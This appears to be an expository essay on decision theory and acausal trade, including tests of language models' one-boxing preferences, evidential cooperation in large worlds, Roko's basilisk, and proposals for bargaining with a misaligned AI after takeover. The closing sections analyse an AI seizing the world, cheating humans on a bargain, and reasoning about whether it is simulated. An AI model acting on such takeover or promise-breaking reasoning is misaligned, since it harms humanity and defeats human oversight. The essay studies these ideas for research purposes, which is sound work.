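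More capable models tend to favour EDT's answers. This trend first appeared in the 2024 work, and Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The correlation between score on the capability questions and a preference against CDT's answers is about 0.8 across models from all developers, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The trend doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT. Anthropic's more capable flagship models are also its newer ones, so any steady change in its training could produce the same trend. The models may also have learned from online forums where many people favour one-boxing.

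Emery Cooper reviewed the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so the model wasn't choosing FDT over EDT. One of these is a disguised smoking lesion problem. Given the tickle defence, both theories let the agent smoke, but Opus chose the answer that corresponds to not smoking. Another 16 disagreements came from questions that also measure something else. For example, one asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Opus said no, which counts as a "CDT" answer, but someone who favours EDT could easily say no too.

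*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal survey, found that leading models say they would take one box and would smoke. An FDT follower would give those answers, but so would an EDT follower who accepts the tickle defence. The termite letter would separate the two better, because an EDT follower pays and an FDT follower refuses. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. In another informal test, Anthropic's model Fable took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think.

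A model's answers to such questions may therefore be weak evidence of how it will play. Claude Haiku could calculate the value of cooperating with a similar agent, but it also cooperated when the similarity score came from coin tosses. The games are closer to real choices than the questionnaires are, but the models played for points that had no further consequences.

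## Acausal trade

The language models that played against similar agents knew that another player existed and what both players could gain. In acausal trade, the parties have to work this out themselves. They can never exchange a signal, but each does something for the other because it predicts that the other will do the same.

Suppose a civilisation on a rocky planet values forests, wherever they grow. Another civilisation, too far away ever to contact, lives on fertile soil and values stone monuments. Both would get more of what they want if the first carved monuments and the second planted trees. The forests would grow on the distant planet, so someone who cares only about her own surroundings has nothing to gain from this kind of trade.

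For the trade to make sense, each party needs four things:

1. It has some reason to think that the other party exists.
2. It knows roughly what the other party wants and can provide it.
3. Its prediction of what the other party will do depends on what it does itself. Otherwise it could keep its resources and expect the same forests.
4. It has an idea of which exchange to make, and the other party has the same idea.

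Suppose each party can give up 1 to provide the other with 3. Let a be the chance that the other party gives if she gives, and b the chance that it gives if she keeps. For a follower of EDT, giving is worth 3a − 1 and keeping is worth 3b, so she gives when

$$a - b > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, giving is worth 1.4 and keeping 1.2. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, the partner is more generous, but giving is worth 1.7 and keeping 2.1. A follower of CDT always keeps, because she treats the partner's choice as fixed, and keeping then leaves her 1 better off.

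The condition is stricter if she doubts that the partner exists. If her credence that it does is e, then e(a − b) must exceed 1/3. At e = 0.5, a − b must exceed 2/3, and if e is 1/3 or less, no difference between a and b is large enough. She also can't assume that every advanced civilisation is willing to trade. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that acausal decision theories may do best by their own standard without helping the agents who follow them gain resources or spread.

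### How expecting a trade can bring it about

Let p be each party's credence that the other will match a gift, and suppose that neither expects to receive anything if it doesn't give. Each party then gives if p is above 1/3. If both start at 0.5, both give, and each gift is matched. If both start at 0.2, neither gives, and the trade they thought unlikely doesn't happen. If both start at 0 or both start at 1, they get the outcome they expected, much as depositors do when they are all sure that a bank will fail or all sure that it will survive.

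A rumour about a bank causes a run because depositors hear it, but neither of these civilisations ever hears the other's forecast. One civilisation's optimism is correlated with the other's only if the same reasoning produces both, so a civilisation that becomes optimistic for a reason the other doesn't share just loses 1. The depositors also find out on Thursday whether they were right, whereas a civilisation that expects no trade will never get evidence that corrects it, and neither will one that carves monuments for a partner who doesn't exist.

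Fixed-point decision theory would have each party pick the better of the two expectations only if it already believed that the other's pick would match its own, which is the link it was trying to establish. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) similarly points out that each party is trying to infer what the other would do given its own choice, while the other is trying to infer the same about it. An agent therefore can't work out a and b before choosing, because she is already making choices while she works them out. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, gave this as one reason to doubt that the idea has practical implications for humans.

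### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes the most developed case for cooperating with distant agents. It combines Hofstadter's superrationality with the view that the universe is very large, or one of many. If so, there are probably many agents who reason much as humans do but want different things. If humans take those agents' values into account, this is evidence that the agents do the same for human values. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

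Gloor (2017) explains in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* why the reasoning needn't be identical. Two deterministic reasoners who use the same method in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions. Anything that bears on the decision has to match, such as the payoffs each expects, but details like the colour of a button can differ.

An agent's help can be returned by someone other than the one she helped. She may help a civilisation that can do nothing for her, because if she does, that is evidence that others in her position also help those who can do nothing for them, and she may be among those they help.

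Treutlein turns this into a formal model. Each of n players lives in a separate universe and has a type t, which describes its values and circumstances. A strategy α assigns an act α<sub>t</sub> to every type. The expected utility for a player of type t is

$$EU_t(\alpha) = u_{t,t}(\alpha_t) + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\, u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'})$$

Here u<sub>t′,t</sub> is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t, and p(t′ | t) is the credence a player of type t gives to any other player having type t′. The first term is the utility she produces for her own values, and the second is the utility all the other players produce for them. The second term is far larger when n is large.

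Suppose a forest-lover lives in a universe where a fraction p of the others love monuments and the rest love forests. If everyone gives, she gains 3 from each monument-lover and loses 1 for each fellow forest-lover, because they are now carving monuments and she cares about their forests as much as her own. Her average gain is 3p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/4.

This also explains why ECL might work with very weak links. Suppose there are a million other civilisations, half of each type, and her giving makes each of them only 0.1 percentage points more likely to give. That is about 1,000 more givers in expectation. The 500 monument-lovers among them bring her 1,500, and the 500 forest-lovers cost her 500, so she expects a net gain of 1,000 for a sacrifice of 1 at home. (Treutlein mentions the argument that even someone with a small credence in EDT should take ECL seriously,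 because so much more is at stake if EDT is right.)

The calculation assumes that her choice is equally good evidence about both types. But agents who share her values may well think more like her than agents who don't. If her giving makes each forest-lover 0.4 points more likely to give and each monument-lover only 0.1, she loses 2,000 from the extra forest-lovers who give and gains 1,500 from the extra monument-lovers. With equal numbers of both, the link to the other type has to be more than a third as strong as the link to her own for these links to favour giving. A large universe makes weak links matter, but its size doesn't determine whether they favour giving.

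The gains also depend heavily on how common she thinks the other type is. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types divide their resources between their two goals, and the value of each goal rises with the square root of the resources put into it. If each type thinks half the others are of the other type, the best symmetrical arrangement makes both about 41% better off. The gain falls to about 5% if each thinks a quarter are, and to 0.6% if each thinks a tenth are. Stuart Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because a rarer partner both receives less and has less to offer. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value rises with the logarithm of resources.

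Oesterheld argued that ECL could change what altruists work on. For example, campaigning for one's own values looks less useful if it is evidence that agents with opposed values are campaigning for theirs. Treutlein's model has a finite number of players, so nobody has yet shown how to apply ECL in an infinite universe, where it is most likely to hold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on ECL up to 2025 but says that ECL isn't one of the organisation's current research priorities.

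### Dividing the gains

With a fixed gift of 1 for 3, only one exchange is possible. Usually there are many, and the parties can't negotiate over which to make. Treutlein illustrates the problem with Alice, who has 10 units of a resource, and Bob, who has 5. Each can spend units on either person's goals. Alice gets 1 point for every unit either of them spends on her goals. Bob's returns diminish, so x units spent on his goals in one place produce √(2x) points.

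If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Bob's first units are worth the most to him, so the efficient deal is for both to spend the same amount x on Bob and the rest on Alice. Both are better off than with no deal if x is between 1.25 and 2.5. Alice prefers 1.25, which gives her 12.5 and leaves Bob at about 3.16, while Bob prefers 2.5, which gives him 4.47 and leaves Alice at 10.

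Oesterheld suggested that everyone put their utilities on a common scale and maximise the same sum. Treutlein proves that the parties must maximise the same weighted sum to avoid waste, but objects that common ways of choosing the scale can leave someone worse off than with no deal. For example, if Alice's and Bob's points are added without rescaling, the total is highest at x = 0.5, where Alice gets 14 and Bob only 2.

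Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Here that means x ≈ 1.85, with about 11.3 for Alice and 3.84 for Bob. The solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so it might serve as a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without communicating. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, also follows from plausible axioms.

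The choice of rule hardly matters in this example, because the two rules give almost the same answer. Even if each party acts on its own favourite deal, so that Alice spends 1.25 on Bob and Bob spends 2.5 on himself, Alice gets 11.25 and Bob gets 3.82. Disagreement is harmful only if each refuses to give anything unless the other accepts its terms, which leaves Alice with 10 and Bob with 3.16. Even very intelligent parties could make that mistake. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* explains that a strategy can be the best one given what an agent knows and still lead to a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

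In larger groups, some members may do better by leaving and trading among themselves, and Treutlein shows that the Nash solution sometimes gives them a reason to do so. Suppose each player's utility is a sum of what the others contribute. A stable division, which gives no subgroup a reason to leave, then always exists if those who leave expect the remaining members to choose the response that is worst for the leavers among those that efficiently serve the remaining members' own interests. If the leavers instead expect the remaining members to go back to pursuing their own goals separately, there may be no stable division.

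Spohn proposed dependency equilibria for linked players. Treutlein generalises them to this setting and proves that every deal that leaves all parties better off than acting separately is a dependency equilibrium. The deals are therefore coherent, but Alice can't use this result to work out which one Bob has in mind.

### Partners who want opposite things

Pascal's wager is the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. A familiar objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish that belief. Acausal trade has the same difficulty. For any agent who would reward building a monument, one can imagine another who hates monuments and would reward not building it. There are also far too many possible agents to consider one by one.

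However, being able to imagine an agent isn't a reason to think it is as common as its opposite. Suppose a monument is worth 3 to a fraction s of the trading partners and −3 to the rest, and that opinion splits the same way on everyone's gifts. Joining the trade is then worth 3(2s − 1) − 1, which is positive if s is above 2/3. The trade is therefore still worth making if 90% approve, but not if only 60% do.

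This objection is weaker against ECL than against acausal trade in general, because ECL concerns only agents who reason as humans do, and humans know something about how such agents come to exist. For example, evolution might produce many species that care about their young, but probably few that care about monuments. This is still not enough to know what most of these agents want, and a trader who guesses will often be on the wrong side of the 2/3 threshold.

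### The trouble with simulating a partner

Some writers use "acausal trade" only for exchanges in which the parties simulate each other, and treat ECL as a separate case that relies on similarity. Treutlein sees no principled difference but thinks trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. A party that simulates another must first find it among all possible minds, then predict a mind that is also predicting it. This regress never ends unless one party takes a shortcut, as FairBot does by searching for a proof.

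Simulating a partner too well is also a problem. Suppose a follower of EDT runs a perfect simulation and sees that her partner gives. Her own choice then provides no further evidence about her partner's, so she keeps. But a partner who could predict this would not have given. Like Parfit's traveller in the city, she needs a policy she settled on earlier and still follows, such as "give if my partner gives".

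Relying on similarity takes less work, since she has to examine only her own reasoning. But she can then only roughly estimate a and b, and people's estimates differ widely.

### When allies disagree about the link

Two allies who want human happiness are deciding whether to spend a little on making paperclips, as evidence that a distant AI that wants only paperclips will spend a little on human happiness. The cost is 1 and the benefit 3, as before. The first ally thinks the AI has a 90% chance of helping if they make the paperclips and a 30% chance if they don't. The second puts the chances at 50% and 45%. The expected benefit is therefore 1.8 higher with the paperclips than without them by the first ally's figures, and 0.15 higher by the second's.

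The allies could look for a different trade they agree about, or average their figures. Averaging gives a benefit of 0.975, slightly less than the cost, and treats both opinions as equally good, however the allies arrived at them. The allies can't find out who was right by waiting, because at least one of each ally's two figures will never be tested.

The allies can test the rules of thumb behind the figures. Each ally used some general method to guess what a complicated reasoner would do, and the same method can be used to predict many other reasoners and calculations whose results they can check. They could run both methods on many such questions, then rely more on whichever does better. A more thorough version would pool both sets of rules and everything both allies have observed, and use a single learner to find which rules work well together. This takes much more work, but it avoids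 overrating a rule that did well only because the other rules on its side were poor.

This is a sensible way to settle the argument, but it depends on the winning method being as good at questions nobody can check as it is at questions somebody can. The allies should also limit how much they learn. If they predict well enough to work out what the AI will do, their own choice will no longer be evidence about what it will do, and they will have nothing left to trade with.

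### If everything is already settled

Some people object more simply that acausal trade makes no sense in a deterministic universe. They argue that the distant civilisation was always going to plant its trees or not, so the total amount of forest is fixed and nothing anyone decides can change it.

If this objection were good, it would apply just as well to wearing a seat belt. *Decisions are not about changing the world* accepts that deciding changes nothing and treats it as learning which world one lives in. An agent who decides to give learns that she lives in a world where agents like her give. A less drastic reply uses Hieronymi's distinction between outcomes that are certain and outcomes that are impervious to our decisions. In her example, a marriage is certain to happen but still depends on the woman's decision.

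Causal decision theorists can accept either reply for seat belts and reject it for distant forests, because a seat belt protects its wearer and they see no comparable way for the forests to depend on a person's choice. The dispute is therefore about what counts as dependence, the question that divides one-boxers from two-boxers, and determinism does little to settle it.

### Roko's basilisk

If distant agents can reward each other without contact, perhaps they can also threaten each other. In 2010 a user called Roko posted the best-known argument of this kind on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. It runs roughly as follows:

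1. A future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, will be able to do so much good that it would rather have existed sooner.
2. People alive today can predict that such an AI might punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help to build it.
3. If they expect the punishment, some of them will help.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to adopt a policy of punishing those who didn't, perhaps by tormenting simulations of them.
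5. So anyone who has understood the argument should help to build the AI.

Roko reported that the idea had given someone nightmares. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned discussion of the idea for five years, which made it famous. Others named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills people who meet its gaze.

The argument fails at step 4. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not, and punishing them uses resources without making it exist any sooner. The AI could gain from a policy of punishment only if people's behaviour depended on whether it had that policy. Roko's readers can't examine an AI that nobody has built. They may fear punishment because of the post, but they would fear it just as much if the AI were never going to punish anyone, so a and b in the earlier calculation are equal. Yudkowsky likewise argued that the AI would have no incentive to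 carry out the punishment and that this kind of blackmail would require knowledge of the AI that humans don't have.

An AI that follows CDT won't punish anyone, because it can't influence the past. An AI that follows ordinary EDT won't either, because it already knows who helped, and punishing those who didn't would give it no evidence that more people had. Of the three theories, only FDT could give the AI a motive to punish, and only if people can predict the AI's policy accurately. This possible motive is why the argument alarmed people who favoured theories like FDT.

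A threatened person who follows CDT or EDT and is convinced that the AI will punish her has a reason to give in, since helping would spare her the punishment. She is safe because she has no good reason to be convinced of that. If she follows FDT, she can refuse even a credible threat, as she would refuse a blackmailer who avoids people who don't pay. Neither refusing nor giving in would reliably protect her from an agent that punishes people whatever they do.

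The objection about opposing preferences also applies here. Readers of the post soon imagined rival AIs that would punish people for helping the basilisk, and nobody has a reason to think such AIs are more or less likely than the basilisk.

Threats are still possible between parties who can predict each other well. In Treutlein's model, the parties' gains depend on what would happen without a deal, so each might prefer a more damaging fallback in order to win better terms. The resulting bargain can leave one party worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and Treutlein proves that it is still a dependency equilibrium. The lack of explicit threats in ECL is some reason to ignore this problem, but Treutlein thinks bargaining theory is relevant to ECL even though it involves no explicit bargaining either.

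### Buying mercy from a misaligned AI

Some people hope that acausal trade could save humanity if an AI that doesn't care about people takes over the world. In 2022 Nate Soares, one of FDT's originators, argued that it couldn't. An AI that wants paperclips and follows FDT cooperates only when that leads to more paperclips. Suppose people release such an AI in the hope that it will leave them half the universe. It has a reason to do so only if they wouldn't have released an AI that was going to cheat them. But they can't read its mind well enough to tell whether it will cheat, so they would release it either way, and it gets twice as many paperclips by cheating. Soares thinks anyone who could tell would understand minds well enough to build an AI that treated people well without a bargain.

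*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a trade with different buyers. In another part of reality, such as another branch of the quantum multiverse, humans may succeed in building an AI that shares their goals and come to control a large part of their universe. They could then run many simulations of societies like ours that are about to build advanced AI. If a simulated AI takes over but commits to leaving the people on Earth alone, the humans outside the simulation would give it ten real planets. The AI has to commit before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.

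An AI that takes over the actual Earth can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let q be its credence that it is. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one planet if it isn't, so it should spare them if 10q exceeds 1 − q, that is, if q is above 1/11. An AI that follows CDT can accept this reasoning too, because in a simulation, sparing people causes it to receive the ten planets. Matolcsi regards that as an advantage, since nobody knows which decision theory the first such AI will follow.

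Several readers replied that the number of simulations doesn't matter. A victorious AI could also simulate its own youth, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible overall would decide based on how much the human survivors could offer. Matolcsi largely accepts this for an AI that reasons in that way, and thinks the survivors could offer enough. One planet is very little for the AI to give up, but it could lose more from delay, because galaxies keep moving out of reach while it works around the people on Earth. Citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or at most one in 100 million if expanding aliens are competing for the space.

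In comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares questioned whether there would be enough survivors. If humanity fails, it may have been so far from succeeding that only a tiny share of branches with the same people turned out differently. If success would have taken 75 lucky quantum coin flips, the chance of surviving would be about one in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and everything the survivors own would hardly buy the rest a single star. Branches that split off earlier might contain more survivors, but those survivors would have many other lost populations to rescue. Matolcsi answered that if the odds were so extreme, Soares's own work on AI safety would be pointless. Soares replied that even if the facts make nearly every branch end the same way, people can be quite unsure which way that is and act on that uncertainty.

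That reply is a fair defence of working on safety, and it also shows how much the trade depends on a number nobody knows. After Matolcsi proposed a bet, Soares conceded that he had been wrong on another point. He had argued that survivors couldn't guess accurately enough which AIs had really taken over elsewhere, and would waste their payments on imaginary ones. The survivors could, for instance, watch for a real alien species in their own region that was about to release such an AI. Soares thinks the scheme then amounts to aliens buying humans from the AI that conquered them, and expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

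The survivors also have to be willing to give up the planets. They will already be safe, and ten planets is a lot to give for one if all planets are equally valuable. Matolcsi would like to commit to the trade now, while still afraid. Wei Dai, another participant, objected that nothing people do today can bind them so far ahead, and compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend all future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the money. The problem is a larger version of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the driver decides whether to stop by guessing what the traveller will do after a million years in the city. Matolcsi published the proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that humans would keep their side of the trade, so the post is itself an attempt at a self-fulfilling prediction.

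*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a bargain with humans, because they couldn't punish it for cheating. This is a strong argument against bargains between an AI and the people it has overpowered, but a weaker one against Matolcsi's version, in which the AI acts first and someone more powerful compensates it afterwards. Matolcsi's version still requires the AI to care about that compensation, and a February 2026 post that links to his raises the question of whether AI systems that seek reward would respond to such distant incentives at all.

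Some participants suggested a wider insurance pool, in which any species that survives its own AI pays to rescue those that don't. Soares expects the premiums to be high, because the members' failures are correlated. In any such pool, one member's willingness to pay is evidence of another's only if they think alike, but if they also think alike about AI, they may all make the same fatal mistake. The title of another follow-up, from May 2025, is a question about whether civilisations should therefore randomise. Civilisations that chose their approach to AI by lottery would be less likely to fail together, though some would have to follow an approach they all thought was worse.
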